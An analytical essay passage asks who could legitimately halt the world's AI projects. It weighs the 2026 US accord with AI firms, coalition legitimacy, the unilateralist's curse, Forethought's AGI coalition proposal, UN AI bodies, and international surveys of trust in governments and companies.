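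Most of this debate concerns what Americans are owed, and when Sanders and Trump speak of the public, they mean the American public. Baig and Annett's point about data also applies to foreigners. If people deserve a share because the models learned from what they wrote, then so does a Kenyan whose posts were in the training data, and American ownership would give her share to someone else. The argument from publicly funded research supports the claims of taxpayers in the countries that paid for it. Neither argument shows that the owners may decide what other countries can build.

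### The accord of September 2026

The American government has so far left the AI companies in private hands. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, let an independent auditor check them, and have a committee of each board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee the whole effort. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

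Critics in the United States thought this relied too much on the companies' goodwill. Robin Jia, a computer scientist, pointed to recent hacking incidents and said it was crucial that the laboratories' aims match the interests of the American public. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation, because the American people bear the consequences of unsafe decisions. In these remarks, neither mentioned the consequences for people in other countries.

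The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes Trump comparing the accord to a constitution and adding, "I signed it as president." A constitution gives officials powers and limits them, whereas the accord only commits companies to check themselves. Even with his signature, it does not authorise them to do anything to foreigners. It probably does not make the United States responsible for what they do either, since it neither gives them governmental powers nor directs their operations.

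A president could go further than granting a licence and instruct Anthropic to halt foreign AI projects. South Korea could then hold the United States responsible for the damage, but the developer in Seoul would still have no duty to obey Anthropic, because the president has no authority over her to pass on, whether by licence or by instruction.

Trump's signature is also not much evidence that a company's plans are sound. On the day he signed, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and described its development as a race with China in which there would be no second place. He would not be a very independent judge of a halt that left an American company in the lead. A foreigner might even trust the company less with his signature, because she would have more reason to see the company as an arm of a rival state.

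## Whether a coalition of states gains standing that one state lacks

An American president has no authority over the developer in Seoul, but the South Korean government has some. If South Korea joined the United States in a halt and wrote it into Korean law, the order would come from a government that already makes laws for her. Each state that joins a coalition adds its authority over people on its own territory, which foreign governments and companies lack.

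A coalition can gain authority over developers without representing most of humanity. The United States and China together have about 21% of the world's people but most of the leading AI laboratories. If each ordered its own laboratories to stop, neither would have to command anyone abroad.

The shopkeeper in Nairobi would still have no part in the decision. A larger coalition might have a better claim to decide for her if it gave more of the affected people a representative, drew on more independent judgments, or prevented any one member from acting alone. A coalition can have one of these advantages without the others.

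### How many people a coalition represents

The shares below are rough calculations from UN population projections for 2026. INED publishes these projections in *All countries*, which gives the world total of 8.3 billion, and in *Population Projections by Country to 2100*.

| Coalition | Share of the world's people | Is Kenya in it? |
|---|---|---|
| G7 (United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Canada) | 10% | No |
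| G7, the rest of the EU, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea | 13% | No |
| The same group with India | 31% | No |
| The 19 countries in the G20 | 57% | No |
| The G20 with all of the EU and the African Union | 79% | Through the African Union |
| The 97 least populous UN members | 3% | No |
| The 97 most populous UN members | 96% | Yes |

India has more people than all the other democracies in the third row combined, so the size of a democratic coalition depends heavily on whether India counts as a democracy. V-Dem, a research institute that rates political systems, reclassified India as an electoral autocracy in 2021.

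Kenya is represented in the G20 only indirectly, through the African Union, which has one seat for more than fifty countries. The host can also keep members away. In November 2025 President Trump said he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit in the United States.

In the UN General Assembly, 97 of the 193 members make a majority, and they could represent from 3% to 96% of humanity. A vote there is weak evidence of how many people support a halt unless someone also counts the populations of the states on each side. Most Assembly resolutions are also only recommendations.

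These totals also matter less to the shopkeeper than whether her own country is a member. Adding India to the democracies more than doubles the number of people represented, but it doesn't give her a government she can help vote out. A smaller coalition that included Kenya would do more for her, though it might do nothing for a farmer in Bolivia.

A government's support for a halt is also weak evidence of how many of its citizens support it. If governments representing 51% of humanity back a halt, and each of them won office with 51% of the vote, they have the support of only about 26% of people.

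### Whether most of humanity may bind the rest

The ten most populous countries have 56.6% of the world's people, according to *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*. If their governments agreed on a halt, they could claim to represent a majority of humanity, but that probably would not entitle them to impose the halt on Kenya. Six of ten neighbours cannot take over the other four's gardens by voting to do so. They would need something like a residents' association that all ten had joined, and even then its rules might not cover gardens.

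Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, argue that the world has no such association. People in different countries do not regularly discuss public issues with one another as members of one political community, and they don't agree on which matters they should decide together. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, a reply to Christiano, instead rejects global democracy on the ground that people in different countries do not yet depend on one another enough. That reason is weaker for AI if a single project could endanger everyone, though people would still not depend on one another closely in most other matters.

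Public opinion may be less of an obstacle than Buchanan and Keohane suggest. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries. They found that international majorities rejected a world government only when the proposal left its form unspecified and the researchers weighted every country equally. But people who are open to a world government might not accept orders from a coalition of ten existing governments.

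Under the UN Charter, member states have agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions, which need nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. If the Council ordered a halt, Kenya would have a legal duty to comply even if it had no seat on the Council at the time. A G7 decision would create no such duty. However, any of the five countries with a veto could use it to protect its own AI projects, so the Council is unlikely to order a halt that one of them opposes.

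Majority support may matter even without prior consent. Waldron thinks people can have a duty to recognise one just and effective institution over its rivals, and one possible reason is that most people would choose it. On this view, majority support can help decide which of several acceptable institutions should run a halt, but it cannot make an unacceptable one binding.

### Why several judgments may be safer than one

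A coalition might also be less likely to halt AI projects by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any one member can do something that affects everybody. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. The more countries there are, the more likely it is that at least one will make this mistake. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, and it arises even if every actor wants what is best for the world.

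Suppose *n* actors each have a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With ten actors and a 5% chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Now suppose that six of the ten must agree. There are 210 ways to choose six actors out of ten, so the chance that exactly six are wrong is

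210 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95⁴,

or 2.7 in a million. The chance of seven or more errors is much smaller still, so the total is about 3 in a million.

This reasoning applies to building a dangerous AI as well as to halting one. If ten developers each have to decide whether superintelligence is safe to build, the most optimistic may build it while the other nine hold back. So the curse is a reason to make both kinds of decision collectively.

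The improvement from 40% to 3 in a million depends on the errors being independent. Ten governments might all rely on the same intelligence report, or on tests by the same AI company. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a shared source misleads all ten, and each government's total chance of error is still 5%. The chance that at least one acts harmfully on its own falls slightly, to about 34%, but the chance that six agree on a harmful act rises to 1%, more than 3,000 times as high as before. Requiring agreement still reduces the risk from 34% to 1%, but this is a much smaller improvement than if the errors were independent. Adding another ally that relies on the same reports would reduce the risk very little.

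Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. If each of ten actors has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a halt that is needed, and any one of them can block it, the chance that the halt fails is again 40%. If six votes are enough, the halt fails only when at least five actors wrongly reject it, which happens about 6 times in 100,000. Bostrom and colleagues use the Security Council veto as an example of this. A majority rule therefore protects better against both kinds of mistake, if the actors honestly want what is best for everyone.

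Actors can avoid the curse without holding a vote or being governments. In their model, letting only the tallest person decide works nearly as well as more sophisticated methods, because the outcome then depends on one judgment instead of many. An actor can also correct for the curse on its own, by asking what being the only one in favour would imply. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects all agents, however they reason. Ten companies could adopt the six-vote rule as easily as ten states could, so the improvement in judgment from forming a coalition favours states over companies only if the states' errors are more independent.

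It also matters who votes. Bostrom and his colleagues mainly discuss a vote among those able to carry out the act, but they recognize that this could be unfair to the people the act affects. It could also bias the result, because actors that thought the act was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to do it. Countries that chose not to acquire the power to halt foreign laboratories would have no vote on whether anyone should use it.

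### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard for when a global institution has a right to make rules. They reject three simpler standards. The first is the consent of all states, which fails because many governments oppress their people and so have no legitimacy to pass on. The second is the consent of democratic states. This is better, but a weak democracy may have little real choice about joining, and the standard does nothing to make an institution answer to people outside democracies. The third is global democracy, which is not possible now.

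Under their own standard, an institution has a strong claim to legitimacy if:

- democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it;
- it does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the right to physical security;
- no feasible alternative would provide much greater benefits;
- it follows its own procedures and pursues the goals it professes;
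- it gives outsiders the information they need to judge it, and lets them challenge its goals and the question of whom it answers to.

Buchanan and Keohane treat most of these conditions as presumptions and allow exceptions in extreme circumstances. The condition about information is especially important because outsiders often cannot check directly whether an institution meets the others. They compare an institution that withholds information to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic examine it. The buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong with the car.

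A government acting alone would fail to meet the first condition, as would a company, because other democracies have not agreed to its action. A coalition of democracies could meet that condition but still fail to meet the last one if it ordered a halt on secret evidence, as the United States did when it cut off foreigners from Anthropic's models in June 2026.

But Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which seldom use force and, they say, need less authority than a state claims. A coalition that wiped the computers of a laboratory in a non-member country would be using the kind of power their standard leaves out, so it might need further justification even if it met all their conditions.

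Their standard does support having more countries inside the institution. They argue that powerful states are generally a greater threat to weak ones when they act outside common rules than when they dominate an institution. Kenya might therefore be safer inside an unequal coalition, even with little influence, than outside it.

### Forethought's coalition

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a coalition of this unequal kind. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which together have about 9% of the world's people. They would fund one project to build AGI, contract the work out to one or more companies, and stop training the most powerful models anywhere else. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and join.

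Votes would be proportional to shares in the project, except that companies could not vote. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders 15% between them, and other countries and investors the remaining 33%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as what values to give the AI or how to enforce the project's agreements, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. If all the shares carried votes, the founders would have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision by themselves.

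Forethought proposes fixing the votes in advance because, if votes followed population, a country could use AGI to create huge numbers of digital citizens and outvote the rest. It weights the votes because, if each country had one, about a hundred small countries would each have at least 100 times as much power per person as the United States. But the weights it chose mainly reflect American bargaining power. The United States' share of the votes would be more than twelve times its share of the world's population.

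The design borrows from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. New members would dilute this share, but never below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the US share, so the United States needed support from some European members. For a few of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

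The United States left developing countries and the UN out of the first talks, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country. But the resulting agreement was temporary, and it promised that all members of the UN's telecommunications agency could join later negotiations on permanent rules. Those rules took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%.

Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes share control and later give some of it up. AGI may be a harder case, because a government that controls it might grow stronger every month and need no cooperation from the countries it disarms. With satellites, the Europeans expected to catch up and so to gain bargaining power, and the network needed a ground station in each country it served. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its lead to grow.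 Forethought's draft treaty sets a deadline for permanent rules, five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first, but does not guarantee outsiders a part in writing them.

### Whether sharing control prevents a takeover

Forethought's main reason for including several governments is to make it harder for one leader to take over. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a footnoted version of its argument, uses a simple model in which each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and *n* of them would have to work together to do it. The chance that all *n* want to is then 0.2ⁿ, which is 20% for one leader and 0.16% for four.

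This calculation also assumes that the risk in each country is independent. But authoritarian movements learn from one another and often gain strength in several countries at once, and a powerful leader can pressure allies. And if decisions needed only a simple majority, an American president would need no allies. Forethought tries to limit this danger by requiring wider support for major decisions and giving every founder's leaders a switch to turn off the project's data centres. It would also split the encrypted model between the founders, so that nobody could run a stolen copy without the others' help.

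These protections would help foreigners as well as members. A president who wanted to use the AI against a laboratory in a country outside the coalition would have to persuade several other governments or defeat the safeguards. This is probably the best reason for the shopkeeper to prefer a coalition to a single state, although she would depend on governments that have no duty to answer to her.

### The case for leaving autocracies out

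Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a global democracy partly because it doubts that the United States would accept the latter. It also thinks the gain from including everyone would be fairly small. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a hundred-million-fold increase, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion is only about a tenfold one. Most beings who matter morally, such as future people and animals, would have no vote under either arrangement. This reasoning gives little weight to the complaint of the 7.5 billion people outside the nine founding countries, who would be represented only in a global democracy, though it may be a sensible way to think about the variety of moral views in charge.

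Its most controversial argument is that including everyone could make authoritarian rule more likely. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of having the military or a strong leader run their own country. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, 31% approved.

The survey appears to be one reported in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Pew reports a median of 31% across all 24 countries, not 64%. Forethought doesn't explain the difference, but it may have weighted countries by population. India, where 85% approved of at least one of these systems, has about two fifths of the people in the countries surveyed. Pew's median gives India the same weight as Sweden, where 8% approved.

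Even if 64% is right, it is weak evidence for excluding autocracies. The survey did not cover China or Russia, and most of the countries it covered hold competitive elections. If the figure is a reason to exclude any countries, they are India, Indonesia and Mexico, where support was highest. People were also judging ways to govern their own country rather than a world project. When Pew Research Center asked people how to improve democracy in their country, no more than 1% in any country suggested replacing it.

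There are better reasons to be wary of giving autocracies votes. Their leaders may not represent their people and could use the project to stay in power. But Forethought acknowledges that excluding them might lead China to race the coalition or fight it. A coalition without China would also have no authority over Chinese developers, and would have to persuade or force them to stop.

### What outsiders would receive

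Forethought proposes that the project offer benefits to countries outside it if they stop training the most powerful models and do not attack its members. These countries could buy access to some of the project's AI, trade in products made with AI, and receive a share of the profits. The members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

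The terms might be attractive to Kenya, which is not training such models. Forethought would reserve 10% of the shares for countries that comply, with half divided equally among them and half by population. If every country qualified, Kenya would get about 0.06%, but a board seat requires more than 1% of the investment.

The shopkeeper would therefore gain some money and protection but almost no say. Forethought admits that its choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by one country. That is a reason to prefer the coalition to a lone government, but it does not answer the "equally unelected" argument, because nine governments she cannot vote out would decide for her instead of one. Kenya's acceptance of the terms would not settle the matter either, since Buchanan and Keohane doubt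 that a weak state consents freely when refusing would shut it out of the world economy.

The promise to respect sovereignty also depends on the members' willingness to keep it. Outsiders would be more secure if some of them, as well as the members, could shut down the data centres, as in Bostrom's proposal that data centres need messages from a group of countries to keep running.

### The UN and the middle powers in late 2026

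The UN includes nearly every government, but its new AI bodies can only advise and discuss. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July. It warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's chairs, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A shared assessment like this would help a coalition judge the danger, and would give countries without their own experts some means of questioning a leading power's claims. But if every government relied on it,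 they could all make the same mistakes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that the panel needs both political support and freedom from political influence.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva a few days later. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) reported that governments, companies, academics and civil society groups were due to spend two days on how to regulate AI. Governments still disagreed about the scope, priorities and form of AI governance, according to the chairs' September summary, cited in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and must also seek agreement among governments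 on priorities in time for a UN review that September. Saint Kitts and Nevis, with fewer than 50,000 people, can thus help to set the agenda, but nobody at the Dialogue can order a laboratory to stop.

Middle powers, countries with less power than the United States or China but more than most, have tried to gain influence by working together. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to do so and said Canada was cooperating with other democracies on AI to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". The American order of June 2026 gave them another reason by cutting off allies without consulting them. But most of this cooperation is meant to secure access to AI and independence from foreign suppliers, not joint control over whether anyone may halt the world's AI projects.

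Forethought thinks a few democracies could form a coalition and then bargain with the United States. The Dutch government could threaten to withhold the machines made by the Dutch company ASML, which the most advanced chip factories need. The coalition could also threaten to build a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI". The Netherlands has about 0.2% of the world's people, so its influence comes from its control over ASML's machines rather than from the number of people it represents. Kenya has nothing comparable to withhold, and would have to hope that the coalition asked for a voice for other countries as well as for its members.

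## What surveys show about trust in governments and companies on AI

Most people would have no vote in a coalition that halted the world's AI projects, but pollsters have asked some of them whom they trust with AI. Their answers show what people believe about a government or company, but don't establish whether it has standing to act for them. Trust also isn't consent, since a patient can trust a surgeon without agreeing to an operation.

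Trust still matters to the comparison because an actor that most foreigners distrust can hardly claim to act in their name and should expect more resistance. If governments earned some recognition abroad simply by being governments, people would presumably trust foreign governments more than foreign companies.

### What foreigners think of the acting government

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 25 countries. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and 3,605 Americans in late March. It asked how much they trusted several countries and organisations "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". In the median country, 55% of people had some or a lot of trust in their own country, 53% in the European Union, 37% in the United States and 27% in China.

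The first of these figures is the highest but matters least here, because it measures people's trust in their own country. For a worldwide halt, the relevant figure is foreigners' trust in the government that imposes it. Median trust is 36% for the United States when American respondents are excluded, and 48% for the EU when its member states are excluded. China's 27% comes entirely from foreigners, because Pew did not survey China. More than half of people trusted the United States in only seven of the 24 other countries, and China in only four of the 25.

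Across the 24 countries other than the United States, a median of 29% trusted China, just seven points below the median for the United States, even though China's government is unelected. Mexicans, Turks, Indonesians and South Africans trusted China more than the United States. In Kenya, where the shopkeeper lives, 62% trusted the United States, 61% China, 58% the EU and 54% Kenya itself. Whether a foreign government was elected seems to have made almost no difference to Kenyans. It may have mattered more to South Koreans, of whom 58% trusted the United States and 21% China, but South Korea is also allied with the United States and has a long history of conflict with China.

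People's general feelings about a country explain much of their trust in it. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that in Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia the figure was 53% on the political right and 15% on the left. Few of these people are likely to have compared American and Chinese AI rules. Their trust could also change quickly, and Pew finished its interviews more than a year before the American order of June 2026 cut off foreign users.

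### Trust in one's own government

The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), Stanford University's yearly review of AI, includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted between 21 March and 4 April 2025. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Singapore came first with 81%, and the United States came last with 31%. Japan, a long-established democracy, was second from last with 32%, while one party has governed Singapore since independence. So democratic governments do not seem to get more trust from their own people on this question.

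Pew and Ipsos surveyed Americans at almost the same time, and Pew found that 44% trusted their country on AI. In Hungary, Pew's figure was 56% and Ipsos's was 33%. Pew asked whether people trusted their country to regulate AI "effectively", while Ipsos asked whether they trusted their government to regulate it responsibly. The two also used separate samples. Differences of ten or even twenty points between surveys may therefore reflect the questions and samples more than any difference in trust.

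Comparing trust in governments and companies is risky when the survey questions differ. In the Ipsos survey, 48% of people trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, and 54% trusted their government to regulate AI. These are different jobs, and someone could trust the same organisation with one and not the other.

### Governments and companies in the same survey

Some surveys avoid this problem by asking the same question about governments and companies. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) asked people how much confidence they had in various bodies "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The table shows the share of people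 with at least moderate confidence.

| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Their own government | 58% | 65% |
| Big technology companies | 64% | 84% |
| Other commercial organisations, such as banks and shops | 60% | 75% |

Companies did better than governments in both groups of countries. The survey's examples of big technology companies were Apple, Meta, Google, Huawei, OpenAI and Tencent, all American or Chinese, so people in the other 45 countries were comparing their own government with mostly foreign companies. People can therefore have more confidence in foreign companies than in their own government.

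That question, however, was about developing and using AI, which is technology companies' main business. When the same researchers asked who should regulate AI, 69% of people agreed that governments and existing regulators should, and 65% agreed that the industry should. International law had the most support, at 76% overall and at least 60% in every country. People could agree with several answers, so they did not have to choose between governments and companies. The results suggest that many people would rather have common rules than leave regulation to either one.

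A newer poll also found that Americans trust companies more than their own elected government to use AI responsibly, though they do not trust either much. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin 2026) describes a survey of 1,048 American adults by the polling company Morning Consult on 6 May 2026. Each group's score is the share of respondents who said it could be trusted to use AI responsibly minus the share who said it could not. AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18 and the federal government −28. The score for AI companies differed greatly by income, at +11 among people earning at least $100,000 and −22 among those earning less than $50,000.

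People in the United States and China trust technology firms more than each other's governments on AI. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the two countries on trust in the organisations involved in governing AI. In both, people trusted their own government most and the rival's government least, with technology firms, the EU and research institutes in between.

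This ranking counts against the idea that governments as such have a better claim than firms to act for foreigners. Americans and Chinese who rank actors this way trust technology firms more than they trust each other's government. They would presumably be more alarmed if the rival government halted the world's AI projects than if a technology company did. But their view of the company would probably depend on where it was based, since neither public is likely to see a leading company from the rival country as neutral. Li also found that people who supported international cooperation, or thought AI was good for society, trusted a wide range of actors more, including the rival government.

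### What Americans want for the most capable systems

None of these surveys provides much evidence about who people think should control an AI powerful enough to halt every other project. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) come closer to addressing this in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by RAND, a research organisation, and asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" AI systems as these became more capable. Respondents had to choose one of seven answers: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of these.

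"None of the above" was the most common single answer. Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, and the US government and private firms each received moderate support. Yet 72% of the respondents had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10.

Sargent and colleagues also estimated how the odds of choosing each answer, rather than "none of the above", changed with people's other views. For each extra point in how important people rated monitoring AI, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership rose by 23% (the coefficient was 0.208, and *e*^0.208 is about 1.23). The same calculation gives a rise of 12% for the US government, and falls of 9% for private firms and 31% for a foreign government.

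This is some of the better survey evidence for preferring governments to companies, because the people who cared most about oversight moved towards their own government and away from private firms. But the evidence applies only to their own government, since they moved away from foreign governments even faster than from firms. By contrast, worry about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing either the US government or private firms. People who see AI as a contest between countries may care more about an actor's nationality than about whether it is a government or a company.

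### Trust in a product and trust in its maker

Having hundreds of millions of satisfied users does not show that the world trusts a company, because people can trust AI chatbots without trusting AI companies. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that consults people around the world about AI, reports that 55% of people trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies. The questions differed slightly. According to the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, it asked whether chatbots would act in people's best interests, and whether AI companies would do what is right. It put both questions to about 1,000 people in each of three rounds in 2025.

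The index also reports that 58% trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, but this doesn't show that they want AI to govern them. In a later round with 1,103 people in 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 65.8% thought AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if its decisions were more accurate than people's. Many respondents seem to draw the same distinction as Estlund, between being right and having the authority to rule.

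In June 2026 the consultancy Public First published a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, most of those who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Respondents trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese and then American ones.

### A foreign government against a foreign company

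No survey described here asks whether a foreign government or a foreign company should decide for the respondent. The RAND survey offers "a foreign government" as an answer, but it does not separate foreign firms from American ones and covers only Americans.

Combining two surveys allows a rough comparison. In 2025, Pew asked people whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI, and Morning Consult asks people in 28 countries whether they trust ChatGPT to do the right thing. The table shows trust minus distrust for each, in percentage points.

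| Country | The United States, to regulate AI (2025) | ChatGPT (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | +68 | +80 |
| South Korea | +32 | +47 |
| Indonesia | +21 | +55 |
| Japan | +9 | +21 |
| Canada | −23 | +3 |
| Germany | −23 | +22 |
| Mexico | −36 | +48 |
| France | −50 | +20 |

ChatGPT is trusted more in all eight countries, and in the twelve other foreign countries that both surveys cover. Part of the gap must arise because ChatGPT is a product rather than a company, and part because the surveys were a year apart. The questions also ask about different kinds of trust. A Mexican who stops trusting ChatGPT can stop using it, but she cannot opt out of American decisions about AI. Still, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the idea that foreigners find an American government's decision more acceptable than an American company's.

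A better survey would put the test case to people directly:

> Suppose [the American government / an American company] could stop every other advanced AI project in the world within a week, including any in your country, because it thought they were dangerous. Would it have the right to make that decision for people in your country?

Each respondent should see only one version, chosen at random. Because the country is the same in both, any difference in the answers would come from the kind of actor. Other versions could name China, or the respondent's own government. The survey should ask separately whether the halt would be a good decision and whether developers in the respondent's country should obey it, since people can easily answer yes to one and no to the other. If about 40% of people said yes, the survey would need roughly 1,500 respondents per version for an 80% chance of detecting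 a five-point difference.

Even Pew's question about trust to regulate AI is very different from asking whether a government has standing to act for foreigners. Someone can trust the United States to write sensible rules for American companies without wanting it to shut laboratories in her own country. Levels of trust in a government to regulate AI are therefore likely to overstate support for that government acting alone.

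### Who answers, and how freely

The surveys that compare governments with companies reach some people much better than others. The Melbourne researchers surveyed people online, and Stanford HAI notes that their Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited participants for its later round through an online platform, and 67% of them were under 35. It describes the exercise as a structured dialogue, not a representative poll. Neither study could include people who don't use the internet.

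Pew interviewed people face to face in Kenya, Nigeria, India and several other countries, so it reached many people who are rarely online. But 49% of Kenyans had heard nothing about AI, and 62% trusted the United States to regulate it, so at least 11% must have trusted a foreign country to regulate something they had never heard of. They may have been expressing goodwill towards America, which is little evidence of their views on a halt.

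In authoritarian countries, people may also hide what they think. Researchers test for this with list experiments, which don't require anyone to reveal their answer on the sensitive topic. They give half of the respondents a list of, say, three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as one expressing support for the government. If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive one.

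In *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019), Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used list experiments in an online survey in China and found support for the regime about 25 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick found a similar gap in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90% of people expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support between 50% and 70%. The researchers consider these figures an upper limit, because some people may not trust the list format either.

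In other cases, fewer people hide their opinions from pollsters. Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments in Russia in early 2015 for *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* and concluded that most of Putin's very high approval was genuine.

These experiments were about rulers, and AI is probably a safer subject for respondents. But asking whether the government can be trusted with AI is still asking about the government. If Chinese respondents overstated their confidence by 25 points, a reported 90% would really be 65%. After such a correction, Li's finding that Chinese people trust their own government most might still hold, or technology firms might rank higher. The correction would matter less for a foreigner deciding whether to accept a Chinese halt, because Pew's figures for trust in China come from people who do not live under its government.
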